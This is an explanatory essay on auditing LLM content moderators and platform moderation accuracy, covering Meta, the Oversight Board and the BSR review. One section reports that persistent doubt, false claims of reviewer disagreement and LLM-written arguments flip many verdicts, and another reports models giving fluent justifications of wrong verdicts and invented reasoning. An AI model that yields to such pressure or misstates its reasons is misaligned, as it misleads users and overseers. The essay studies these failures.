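The judgement a model learned in training can override the written policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that broke a policy, deleting only the rule it broke, and running the models again. A model that follows the written policy should then call the content safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent when it generated reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to enforce written policies, did so only 36 percent of the time.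 If a platform using such a model dropped its ban on swearing, the model might keep flagging much of the swearing it had flagged before.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes training meant to make a model apply the written rules rather than memorise which kinds of content are usually bad. Its developers change the rules attached to an example and recalculate the right answer each time. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions. A platform that uses a model trained this way probably also gets those experts' interpretation of words like "dehumanizing".

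Other companies can shape the verdict more directly. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the company behind a general-purpose model often adds its own instructions, which take priority over the platform's. A platform can also adopt someone else's policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made prompts for protecting teenagers. These may well be better than what a small company would write, but a site that uses them adopts OpenAI's view of what teenagers should see.

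It is hard to tell whether a wrong verdict comes from the policy, the model or the combination of the two. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, argue that AI systems in effect generate "rules by the millions", tiny rules that nobody wrote and that escape ordinary oversight. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt, the reason for it, and the verdicts before and after. This would at least show when an edit changed the outcome.

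### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of a written policy, because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of how LLM moderators handle the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59 percent of the posts.

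The researchers tested each moderation model alongside a related general-purpose model: Omni-Moderation (the model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint) with GPT-4o, WildGuard with WildChat, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3. They used Perspective as the older baseline.

None of the policies examined clearly tells a model to remove reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard's definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people for personal characteristics, which a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed slur doesn't do. ShieldGemma's policy is more ambiguous, because it prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. WildGuard's documentation names a category for toxic language and hate speech without defining it.

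The systems agreed poorly with the community's labels. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the best, Llama 3's, was 0.04. Perspective was among the weakest at recognising reclaimed uses. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

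WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use as harmful. Llama Guard also flagged most reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word, and it usually gave "hate" as the hazard whether or not the use was reclaimed. Omni-Moderation erred in both directions, giving many reclaimed uses raised scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory uses of the b-word scores close to zero.

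Chance and Chang then tried to correct the systems by changing the prompt. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. But the average probability of a violation also fell for derogatory uses, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal (0.13 and 0.15), and for the b-word the probability fell further for derogatory uses. The change mostly made the model flag less of everything, much as raising the threshold would.

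Because 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, a program that never flagged anything would have an F1 score of about 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved result, even though it would let through every attack in the sample.

Among the general-purpose models, a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Part of the benefit may have come from the prompt's instruction to assume that each author belonged to the community in question, rather than from the definitions. The human annotators had been given the same instruction, but the original prompt left it out, so at first the models and the annotators were answering different questions. A real platform often doesn't know who the author is, and without that knowledge even a community member might read some of these posts as attacks.

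The audit has other limits, most of which Chance and Chang acknowledge. The sample is small, and nearly half of it comes from Dynahate, a dataset whose creators had people write text to fool classifiers, so it doesn't represent everyday conversation. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots.

The systems also return different kinds of answers, which the researchers had to convert into one label. They counted "unsafe" from Llama Guard or a probability above 0.5 from ShieldGemma as "derogatory", but a post can be unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur, such as a threat elsewhere in the text. The researchers also report written reasons from Omni-Moderation, which normally returns only scores, but barely explain how they obtained them. The ranking of the systems is therefore uncertain, but neither the sample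 size nor the conversion can account for a tool flagging all the reclaimed uses it receives.

Chance and Chang conclude that platforms should automate only decisions that don't depend on who is speaking, and leave the rest to people. They expect similar failures with other speech that outsiders misread, such as the mock insults known as "reading" in queer communities.

### Rewording the policy

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts it produces. Palla and colleagues tested this by writing one policy in several styles and having GPT-4o-mini classify music playlist requests under each version. Bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and wordy descriptions the lowest. A version with altered punctuation and a concise version were both 79 percent accurate but produced different verdicts on some requests. Gomez and colleagues had found the same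 pattern when they retrained a classifier with different random seeds.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a stricter test on newer models. The models judged whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had acted safely under the original and reworded versions of a written policy. Three people checked that each rewording kept the policy's meaning. The researchers also ran the original wording several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

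Rewording the rules changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond that chance rate. Moving exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the start was the most disruptive edit for three of the four main models. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases, where human annotators gave the same answer under strict and lenient standards.

When Weng and colleagues made a strict policy lenient, 32 to 71 percent of the models' verdicts changed, almost all towards "safe". They conclude that models react to real changes of policy and to mere rewording with "comparable strength", but their own figures show a much bigger reaction to real changes, so the models did respond to the policy, with some noise.

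A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than after a rerun with the same wording. Of the changes, 31 percent were in clear cases, but those may be random variation. This is encouraging for platforms that can afford such a model, though the test covered agents' actions, not social media posts.

A platform could avoid depending on the wording of its policy by giving the model past decisions instead of rules. In the tests on Bluesky posts, Gemini did about as well with examples (an F1 of 0.59) as with the written policy (0.60), at roughly three times the cost. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes dropping the LLM's verdict altogether. Each sufficiently similar past case counts as a vote for its own label, and the platform changes its policy by relabelling cases. The value judgements then lie in which precedents are chosen and how similarity is measured, and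 users can't look up the rule before they post.

### Arguing with the moderator

Users who appeal may one day argue directly with an LLM moderator, or have a chatbot argue for them. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on tasks that included judging toxic text. Trivial changes, such as adding a random string of characters to the prompt, altered 2 to 9 percent of verdicts. Arguing had a much larger effect. On yes-or-no questions about toxicity, ten rounds of mild doubt changed an average of 19 percent of verdicts, and repeated false claims that other reviewers disagreed changed 25 percent. Arguments written by another LLM changed 69 percent, and across all tasks they changed 62 to 91 percent.

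Between 56 and 63 percent of the verdict changes caused by scripted pressure moved away from the correct answer, as did 70 percent of those caused by an LLM persuader. This doesn't mean that the arguments were worse than useless, because a model that is right 70 percent of the time and changes its yes-or-no answers at random would also make 70 percent of its changes for the worse. But an appeal process that does no better than chance rewards persistence, and users would win more often by having a good chatbot than by having a good case.

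The researchers deliberately chose borderline examples. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the LLM persuader was just as effective. They also didn't test how easily people change their verdicts under the same pressure. Most LLM moderators today deliver one verdict and never receive a reply, so the low rates of change under trivial edits are more relevant for now.

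Verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine models initially disagreed, which is another reason to send a post to a person when models disagree about it. For appeals, a platform could have a different reviewer judge the post from scratch, with the user's explanation as evidence, instead of letting the user debate the model that made the first decision.

### Whether the reasons are the real ones

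An explanation helps a user only if it reflects why the platform acted. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated LLM explanations of why posts had been flagged as hate speech. English and French explanations averaged around 4 out of 5 or higher for both content and fluency, but Greek ones scored lower. When the classification was wrong, the explanation was usually still fluent and tended to include extra details to justify the mistake. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic the text was. A user whose post was wrongly removed may therefore receive a fluent explanation of a violation that did not occur.

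Chance and Chang found signs that models take the reasons they give from the prompt. After the researchers added definitions to the prompt, words from them, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", which had not been among the top terms before, became one of the most common terms in explanations of why a use was *derogatory*. Without the definitions, the explanations had more often mentioned features of the post, such as emojis or hashtags. The new explanations sounded closer to the policy but gave the user less information about the post.

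OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard generates before its verdict can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

Majumdar and colleagues found that two models cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict and different rules when they disagreed, so the citations are at least connected to the decisions. But the same pattern would appear if a model produced its verdict first and then a rule to fit it.

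The deletion experiment in *LPG* suggests a more direct check. If a model cites a rule against threats, the platform can delete that rule from the policy and run the post through the model again. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the post, the cited rule didn't produce the verdict. A platform could test a sample of removals this way before promising users that its explanations are accurate.

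### Accuracy and legitimacy

*Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) sets out the usual case for these systems. They have learned from a vast range of writing, so they can recognise irony and idiom that older classifiers miss. They can also adapt quickly to events such as a new wave of online hatred, and can explain their decisions. But a model can use only the context it receives. Huang cites the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead", which is affectionate if William supports the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, but may remind a Dutch reader of a slur from the Second World War.

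Huang mainly argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy. Accuracy requires a right answer, and contested cases may not have one that everyone accepts. Even judges with months to consider a case disagree. By Huang's count, 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in 20 years had dissents. Huang also warns that high average accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one minority.

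Huang argues that platforms should aim for legitimacy, meaning that people have good reason to accept the platform's power over their speech. Easy cases need correct, fast and transparent decisions. A case is hard if the facts are unclear, if the rules are vague or conflict, or if following a rule's text would defeat its purpose. Facebook faced such a conflict when it removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Its rule against child nudity applied to the picture, but the public had an interest in seeing evidence of war, and Facebook eventually restored it. In hard cases, Huang wants the platform to give serious reasons and let users take part in the process.

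On this view, LLMs are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, gathering context for human reviewers, drafting explanations and helping users make their case. Huang doubts LLMs are worth the cost and delay for easy cases. This objection still applies to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI advises against running on every post.

Later evidence casts more doubt on Huang's hopes for explanations. If a model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong decisions, users may accept removals they should challenge. Huang insists that an explanation address the facts and the rules, and by that standard a polished justification of a mistake adds no legitimacy. But someone then has to check the explanations, which raises the question of accuracy again. Sorting easy cases from hard ones has a similar weakness. WildGuard's yes-or-no flags did not identify reclaimed slurs as hard cases,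 so a platform relying on them would have treated every one as easy.

Neumann and colleagues argue that LLMs should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. One could answer that the company is responsible whichever tool it uses, and that no company could have people decide every case on a large platform. Their argument is more persuasive for volunteer-run forums, where moderators discuss difficult posts and use what they learn to revise the rules. If a model takes over those decisions, the volunteers may still write the rules but will have less experience of where the rules go wrong.

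## Turning a platform's stated principles into tests

Platforms publish principles as well as rules, but a principle such as "dignity" is too abstract to test moderation against directly. Someone has to decide what it commits the platform to before anyone can calculate a measure such as a false positive rate. This work has barely begun for the newest systems. In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited the public to suggest ways to test and audit LLM moderators, for industry-wide guidance that the Board is preparing.

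### What platforms say they stand for

In its *Community Standards*, Meta calls its commitment to expression "paramount" and names four values for which it will limit expression. Authenticity means that people shouldn't misrepresent who they are or what they are doing. Safety covers content that could contribute to physical harm, and privacy covers personal information. Dignity means that all people are equal in dignity and rights, so users shouldn't harass or degrade others. Bickert (2019), in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards*, presented these values as expanding three older aims, which were to give people voice, keep them safe and apply the rules consistently around the world. Meta restated the last aim in *The Community Standards apply the same to everyone, everywhere* (2024).

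Other platforms describe their aims in reports they file under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compares the 2025 reports with earlier ones. In its report, YouTube stresses the public's interest in access to content and the need to avoid "over-restrictive or improper content removals". X mentions working with campaign groups on hate speech and taking part in an EU code of conduct against it. Bernard considers this at odds with the public positions of X and its owner, so an auditor would have to decide which of X's statements to test it against.

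Meta has also committed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard, in its *Corporate Human Rights Policy*. Under these principles, a company should avoid harming people's rights through its own activities and try to prevent harm directly linked to its products. It should also track whether its measures work and report on them publicly.

### The human-rights test for limits on speech

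The Oversight Board judges whether Meta may remove a post using a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how governments may restrict speech. Its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) applies the test to two Facebook posts from before the European elections of June 2024, both of which Meta had left up. In one, a Polish far-right party used "murzyn", a word for Black people that the main Polish dictionaries now class as offensive. In the other, a German page said the country needed no more "gang rape specialists".

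The test first requires legality, meaning that rules must be public and clear enough for users to follow, and must not let moderators decide as they please. The Board did not object to the hate speech rules on this ground, but it had found that Meta enforced one version worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English. A platform can check for this problem by comparing the published rule with the enforced one in every language.

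A restriction also needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. The Board accepts that Meta's rule against hate serves equality and non-discrimination.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It must protect somebody, intrude on speech as little as possible and do no more harm than the protection justifies. A classifier whose removals are mostly mistaken restricts a lot of speech for little protection. A platform also shouldn't delete a post if a warning would work as well. Meta told the Board that over 12 weeks in 2023, users who were notified that their post might break the rules deleted it more than 20 percent of the time.

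A majority of the Board wanted Meta to remove both posts, partly because repeated slurs and generalisations make discrimination and violence more likely even if no single post does. The minority would have left both up, arguing that neither called for anything beyond voting and debate, and that "cumulative harm" is too elastic to justify removal. Both sides applied the same test to the same posts, so the test can show where people disagree about a removal but can't always settle it.

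### From a principle to a pass mark

To test a principle, a platform has to derive a specific claim from it, then choose a measure, a sample, a pass mark and a remedy. The table uses invented numbers to show one way a platform could test a promise of dignity and voice for all groups.

| Step | Voice | Dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People in every group can speak and be spoken about | Nobody has to put up with degrading attacks |
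| Claim | The platform is no more likely to remove an acceptable post because it mentions a particular group | The platform is no more likely to miss an attack because of the group it targets |
| Measure | False positive rate by group | Recall by group |
| Sample | 3,000 acceptable posts that mention each group, and 3,000 that mention none | 800 attacks on each group, found without the classifier's help |
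| Pass mark | No group's rate is more than 1 point above the rate for posts that mention no group | No group's recall is more than 5 points below the average |
| Remedy | Restore the posts, cancel the penalties and correct the classifier | Remove the posts and retrain the classifier on the kinds of attack it missed |

Suppose the platform wrongly removes 1 percent of the acceptable posts that mention no group and 3 percent of those that mention Muslims. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the platform has clearly failed the voice test. It should publish the results of both tests together, because a platform that removed nothing would pass the voice test.

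The platform should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because otherwise it may choose one it has already met. It can also declare an error budget, the share of wrongful removals it will accept, and stop automatic removals wherever errors exceed that share. Any remedy should reach everyone affected, including people who never appealed.

These tests sort posts by the group they mention. To find bias against the way a group speaks, a platform would have to sort posts by the author's group, which requires knowing or guessing its users' race or religion. Meta (2024) reported that it had tested a method for measuring differences in users' experiences by race and ethnicity, and was exploring further options while "balancing privacy concerns".

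### How many removals to review

Meta puts its precision on Facebook at around 91 percent worldwide in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). An auditor who wants the precision of one slice, meaning one defined part of moderation, such as one rule in one language over one period, has to sample that slice separately. Let p be the precision the auditor expects to find in the slice and e the margin of error the auditor will accept. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the number of randomly chosen removals to review is

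n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

With p = 0.91 and e = 0.02, n is about 790. Auditing one rule in the EU's 24 official languages would therefore take about 19,000 reviews. At three minutes each, that is about 950 hours, a small amount of work for a company of Meta's size.

Halving the margin of error to 1 point quadruples the number of reviews needed, and auditing a second rule doubles it. Comparing two languages is less exact than measuring one, because chance affects both samples. With 790 reviews in each language, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

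The formula covers only sampling error. If reviewers misjudge 5 percent of both the correct and the wrongful removals, a true precision of 91 percent will look like 87 percent, however large the sample. A sample of removals also excludes everything the platform left up, so it can't provide either measure in the table.

### The same removal, before and after a rule change

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called "recent elections" a catalyst. The Oversight Board explains that Meta protects immigrants only from attacks in the policy's top tier, and that one of the changes moved accusations of less serious crimes to a lower tier. A post claiming that most migrants are thieves therefore used to break the rules but is now allowed.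 Claims that most migrants are violent criminals or sexual predators are still banned.

Meta would have been right to remove the post about thieves on 6 January but wrong to remove it two days later, even with the same classifier, score and threshold. Meta also applies its new rules to old posts, so a post that had been a violation for years could become acceptable as soon as the rules changed.

Changing a rule affects every accuracy figure for the classifier that enforces it. Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts, of which 910 break the old rule, and misses another 390 violations. Its precision is 91 percent and its recall is 70 percent. If the new rule allows 60 of those 910 posts and 140 of the 390 it missed, precision falls to 85 percent and recall rises to about 77 percent.

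Comparing published figures from before and after the change is therefore risky. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in early 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. That could be because the rule was narrower or because people posted less hate. Meta had also started requiring more confidence before removing posts and waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that the figures for that quarter probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms. Meta could isolate the effect of the rule change by having reviewers label one random sample of posts under both the old and new wording.

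### Whether the rule is right

Both tests in the table take the platform's rules as given. They don't check whether those rules fit the platform's principles, which is disputed in Meta's case. Meta (2026) lists the change to its rules among its measures to protect freedom of expression, whereas OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* argues that the change breaks Meta's own human-rights policy.

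*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the old and new texts of Meta's hate speech policy. The new one explicitly allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and it no longer mentions that hate speech can lead to offline violence. EFF objects that Meta is applying its looser standard selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. This objection is strong because it relies on Meta's own promise of equal dignity, which is hard to reconcile with a special exception for one kind of insult against some groups.

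The dispute also raises the factual question of whether Meta assessed the policy change's effects on people's rights beforehand. The Guiding Principles expect such an assessment for any major policy change. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (April 2025), the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the change hastily, with no public information about any assessment. Meta replied on its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) that it had assessed the risks beforehand. The Board also requested regular public reports on the effects on immigrants, but Meta agreed only to consider whether these were feasible. An auditor could check Meta's claim about the earlier assessment by asking to see the original and checking its date.

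Measurement also can't rank conflicting principles. Meta calls expression paramount but limits it for the sake of four other values, without saying how much weight each carries. When Meta asked the Board to review an account ban over threats and slurs against public figures, it said in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* that the cases created "tension between our values of safety, voice, and dignity".

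Platforms sometimes settle such conflicts in details that few users see. Meta bans posts that call immigrants sexual predators if they refer to more than half of the group, but its internal guidance is to leave a post up when this is unclear, so it kept the German post. The Board's majority wanted to reverse the presumption, so that users would have to write "some immigrants". Meta refused because this could restrict legitimate speech, and the Board's minority thought it would burden users unfairly. Researchers could measure how many posts Meta would remove under each presumption and how readers understand those posts, but somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable to stop one attack.

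The platform can at least state its choice openly. A UN expert on free expression, whom the Board quotes, has said that companies should explain in advance where their rules differ from international standards. An auditor can check whether a company has done this but can't prove that the explanation is right.

### The BSR review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

In September 2022, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and business network, published the most detailed public check of Meta's moderation against its human-rights commitments. It covered May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Meta commissioned the review after the Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

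BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew posts. It couldn't say how much content Meta should have removed, because no data existed on how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules. It judged Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail. When BSR reports over-enforcement or under-enforcement, it means only that it found instances of each.

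The review found that Meta wrongly removed content and missed violations in both languages, but it wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because they were trained on decisions by reviewers who didn't know the language and culture well enough.

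Some of the failures came from human decisions rather than classifiers. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and Meta's search then hid #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Meta also banned praise of organisations it considered dangerous, including praise for what they did in government, and it chose these organisations partly from US terrorism designations. Palestinians were more likely to break this rule because Hamas governed Gaza, and the penalties were especially severe. If Meta removed a post by mistake, the penalty stayed on the user's account unless the user appealed.

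BSR found unintentional bias, where policies that looked neutral affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no sign that Meta or its employees had meant to treat one group worse. The clearest example of this bias is the rule on dangerous organisations, which would have affected Palestinians more even if moderators had applied it without error. The comparison between the languages is weaker evidence of bias because it adjusts for the number of speakers but not for how often they broke the rules.

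BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, promised to study six more and declined one, which was to fund research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media (Meta, 2022). The table shows what happened to some of the others, according to that response and the updates in Meta (2023), Meta's 2024 report and Meta (2025).

| Recommendation | Outcome |
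|---|---|
| Build a working Hebrew classifier | Launched by September 2022 |
| Make penalties under the dangerous-organisations rule more proportionate | Meta stopped penalising accounts for some unclear references |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Launched in November 2024 |
| Publish the number of government reports about posts that may break Meta's rules | Still in progress in December 2025 |
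| Track how much hate targets each group | Dropped |

Meta's final update is generous in counting 16 recommendations as "fully implemented". In the same document, Meta defines a completed item as full or partial implementation of what it had committed to do. The 16 include three recommendations that Meta had agreed to carry out only in part.

The Hebrew classifier also did less than its "complete" status suggested. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after the 7 October 2023 attacks that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* summarises a press report on internal documents showing that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta said it checked accuracy in other ways, including with Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

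Government reports are a similar case. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced the report in which Meta marked a very similar recommendation from the Board complete. The figures Meta cites as evidence cover EU countries and Türkiye, but BSR had specifically named the office of Israel's State Attorney.

The dropped recommendation matters most for testing, because Meta can't calculate recall by group unless somebody records which group each attack targets. In 2022 Meta cited the risk of profiling as one difficulty, and in 2025 it gave a lack of resources as the reason. Profiling would be a serious concern if Meta had to label its users, but an audit would only need to label the targets of attacks in a sample of posts.

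### Three ways to audit against values

Meta described BSR's work as a rapid alternative to a full human-rights impact assessment, which examines how a company's actions affect internationally recognised rights. Ethics-based auditing, which the researchers Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi have helped develop, instead checks whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. A third approach, value-sensitive design, starts with the people a system affects and what they care about. The table applies each approach to the blocked hashtag.

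| Approach | What an auditor would ask about #AlAqsa | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based auditing | Was the block consistent with Meta's promise of voice, and who approved it? | A company with vague principles can pass easily |
| Value-sensitive design | What did worshippers, journalists and moderators need from the blocklist? | People's values conflict, and listing them doesn't settle which should prevail |
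| Human-rights impact assessment | Whose rights did the block harm, how badly, and can Meta repair the damage? | The auditor needs internal data and has to judge severity |

The chain from principle to pass mark is a form of ethics-based auditing. It is easy to repeat, but it covers only harms that somebody has already turned into a claim. Northeastern University's *Stakeholders and Values* shows how value-sensitive design can identify more harms. It considers moderators who have to read repugnant posts, victims of stalking, people living under oppressive governments, and people who don't use the platform. It also notes that abusers file false reports to get members of historically oppressed groups removed. Testing the classifier alone would miss that abuse, so a platform should ideally do this stakeholder analysis before it builds the tool.

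A human-rights assessment is more useful when the company's own principles or rules are in doubt, because the company did not write the standard. Assessors can also give more weight to some mistakes than to others. Meta's human-rights policy ranks harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect, whether they can be repaired and how likely they are. An ordinary precision figure gives every wrongly flagged post the same weight, whether it is a journalist's war report or a joke about football, but BSR considered wrongful penalties in May 2021 especially severe for activists and journalists.

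### Whether a review gives the company cover

Critics say such exercises mainly make the company look responsible. Meta commissioned BSR's review, supplied much of the data, and said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted the findings. BSR warned readers not to treat its report as an audit or certification. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, accused Meta of marking several recommendations complete too early. Human Rights Watch (2023) documented further removals of peaceful posts supporting Palestine after October 2023, and blamed flawed policies, inconsistent enforcement and too much reliance on automation. SMEX reports that Meta continued throughout 2024 to remove too much content from Palestinians and too little incitement in Hebrew, despite its statements about respecting freedom of expression.

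Yet Meta's critics also found the review useful. Rights groups had called for an independent investigation for years, and they commended the review's release in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, another digital-rights group, said, "Now we have the receipts to prove it." Critics could now cite findings by a consultancy that Meta had chosen, and check Meta's later actions against the review's recommendations. The review also led to practical changes, such as better routing of Arabic dialects.

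This is a good argument for publishing reviews, but it doesn't show that moderation improved. Meta's updates describe new systems and policies without giving error rates from before and after the changes. For example, in 2025, a year after launching dialect routing, Meta said it expected the system to reduce errors but published no measurement of whether it had. A company would find it much harder to use a review to deflect criticism without improving if it agreed at the start to repeat the same measurements a year later and publish the results, whatever they were.

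## What platforms measure about their own accuracy

In December 2025, Meta began regularly publishing the precision of its removals, meaning the share that were correct. The figure comes from a check that many platforms use. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work for Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that platforms typically have experts audit a random sample of enforcement decisions, then report the precision.

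### Judging a sample again

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company does this. Reviewers take a sample of the posts Meta has acted against and label each one as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta then estimates precision from these labels and gives a range to allow for chance. (Meta's worked example contains a slip, with "incorrectly identified as violating" where it must mean "correctly".)

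This check is good at catching faults that make a system depart from the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". Reviewers judging a fresh sample during that period would have found many more harmless posts than usual, but a figure for the whole quarter would barely have changed. If wrongful removals doubled for one week out of 13, the quarter's total would rise by only about 8 percent.

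Human review of a sample can't find mistakes that the reviewers share with the system. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the people who produce the accuracy figure use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they are checking. BSR found that Meta's Arabic classifiers had learned partly from reviewers who didn't know the language and culture well enough. Suppose such a classifier removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them because it mistakes a harmless local idiom for a threat. If the people checking the sample misread the idiom too, they will uphold those removals, as will a third reviewer with the same training, and the measured precision will be 20 points too high.

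Meta's other figures show that such measurements depend on the reviewers who label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, and that of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to improved reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. People may therefore have posted no more of this content than before. If the same reviewers labelled the precision samples, measured precision probably rose too, because they would have counted more of the removed posts as violations.

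### What 91 percent leaves out

For that quarter, Meta put precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. At the end of the first half of 2026, it reported about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram. Precision appears to have improved substantially on Instagram but may not have improved on Facebook. Meta's summaries omit the ranges described in its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change is due to chance.

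Meta also gave a more flattering figure for 2025, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people produced. Both figures can be true, because Meta removed less than 1 percent of all content. But any system that rarely removes anything will do well on the second measure. Meta counted hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals.

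A global precision figure is also a poor guide to precision under any single rule. If hateful conduct accounted for 2 percent of Meta's removals, halving precision under that rule from 90 to 45 percent would lower the global figure by only 0.9 percentage points. On its page for hateful conduct, Meta lists prevalence, the amount of content it acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it, how much users appealed, and how much it restored, but not precision or recall. Meta samples posts in several languages but doesn't break down its published precision figures by language or targeted group. It says the measurement covers most of its enforcement actions under the Community Standards, but doesn't say which ones it omits.

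Bluesky's public records show how one kind of content can dominate an average accuracy figure. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels that the platform's moderation service had put on posts in 2025, of which 7.3 million were "porn". A precision figure that counted every label equally would therefore mostly measure how well Bluesky recognises pornography. Labelling times also varied by category. Half of the "porn" labels appeared within about seven seconds, whereas half of the "rude" labels took more than eight days.

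The same audit shows that a platform can hide how much harmful content it misses by publishing precision alone. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 labelled posts and another 1,000 drawn at random. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7 percent of the labelled posts. But in the random sample, Bluesky's recall was 22.2 percent, so it had missed more than three-quarters of the posts they considered harmful. The exact figures are uncertain, but Majumdar and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, also found high precision and low recall in their own random sample.

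### Looking for what the platform missed

Measuring recall from a random sample takes a lot of labelling, because violations are rare among the posts a platform leaves up. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows in a simulation that it is more efficient to divide posts into groups with a classifier and sample each group separately, a method called stratified sampling.

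Meta's prevalence figures don't measure what share of violations the platform catches. If 0.1 percent of what people see breaks the rules, the platform may have caught nearly all the violations, or there may have been few to catch.

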